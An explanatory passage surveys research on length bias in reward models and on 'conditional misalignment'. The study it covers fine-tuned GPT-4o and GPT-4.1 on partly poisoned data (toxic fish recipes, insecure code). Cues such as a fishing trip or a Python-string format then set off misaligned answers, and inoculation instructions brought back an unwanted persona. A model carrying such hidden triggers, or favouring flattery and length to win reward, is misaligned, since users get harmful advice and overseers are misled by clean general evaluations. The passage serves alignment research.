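Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction for length bias in reward models. Across all answers, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same question, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter ones. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift in bias. They recommend comparing the answers that a language model gives after training with and without the correction, and tracking other features such as confidence and flattery, though the tester must still name the features to track.

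### Cues in fine-tuning data

Context can become a cue when only some of the fine-tuning examples show an unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it misbehave much more widely, for example by giving harmful advice on other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Mixing ordinary examples in with the bad ones seemed to prevent it.

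In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether diluting harmful training data with safe data removes misaligned behaviour or ties it to a context. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish. Every fish recipe contained something poisonous, and every other recipe was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making money in the maritime industry.

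A short calculation suggests why dilution might have this effect. Suppose the model only has to predict whether a recipe is poisonous. If it ignores fish, the best it can do is to assign a probability of 20% every time, which gives an average loss of

−0.2 × ln 0.2 − 0.8 × ln 0.8 = 0.50

If the model uses fish as a cue for poison, its loss can fall to zero. If the training set contained only poisonous fish recipes, the loss could reach zero without the cue, so the model wouldn't need to learn it to lower the loss. The safe recipes make the cue useful. Adding more of them doesn't remove the correlation between fish and poison, because none of them contains fish.

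The results were stronger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to general questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code data, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code, they were still 22.3% and 31.2%. For some questions, the rate was highest at an intermediate mixture, so even when the cue is present, diluting the insecure code doesn't always reduce misaligned answers steadily.

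Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o's rate of the behaviour was close to zero on general questions but still slightly higher, at 0.41%, with the coding cue. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept preferences from an earlier stage of training.

Dubiński and colleagues used small fine-tuning runs and deliberately bad data, so their rates can't be used to estimate the rates in commercial models. But the conditions are realistic, because developers combine data from many sources with different formats. Dubiński and colleagues cite Murray and colleagues (2026), who found that leading models had learned accidental links between formatting and content from such data.

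### Where the comparison with the maze breaks down

Text has far more proxy features than the maze's one or two, and they change together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as separate biases, but an answer with more paragraphs is usually longer too. No generator can vary these properties independently while keeping the content the same, so researchers have to rely on rewrites that may change something else.

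The maze's reward code is correct whatever the colours are, but for open questions the available standard is human judgement, and people may genuinely value a list or a longer explanation. Preference data also leaves part of the reward undetermined, as in inverse reinforcement learning, because adding the same amount to both answers' scores changes no preference. That is harmless in itself, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data can also fail to separate a misleading feature from a relevant one.

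Pretraining gives language models an advantage over maze agents, which start with random weights and have to learn what an exit is. Srivastava and colleagues could ask a language model to name qualities such as accuracy and to change one of them in an answer. But the knowledge gained in pretraining can also extend a cue to related topics. The unwanted behaviour carried over from the fish recipes to questions about the maritime industry, presumably because the model already connected fish with the sea.

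A developer can also tell a language model what the goal is, which was impossible with the maze agents, but instructions can themselves become cues. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that makes an unwanted behaviour seem acceptable, then removes it afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with data that taught GPT-4.1 an unwanted persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never took on the persona, but with the training instruction they did so almost every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although these varied widely between training runs.

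The effect was weaker when the training data were closer to the model's own behaviour. In another experiment, models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it from the same answers.
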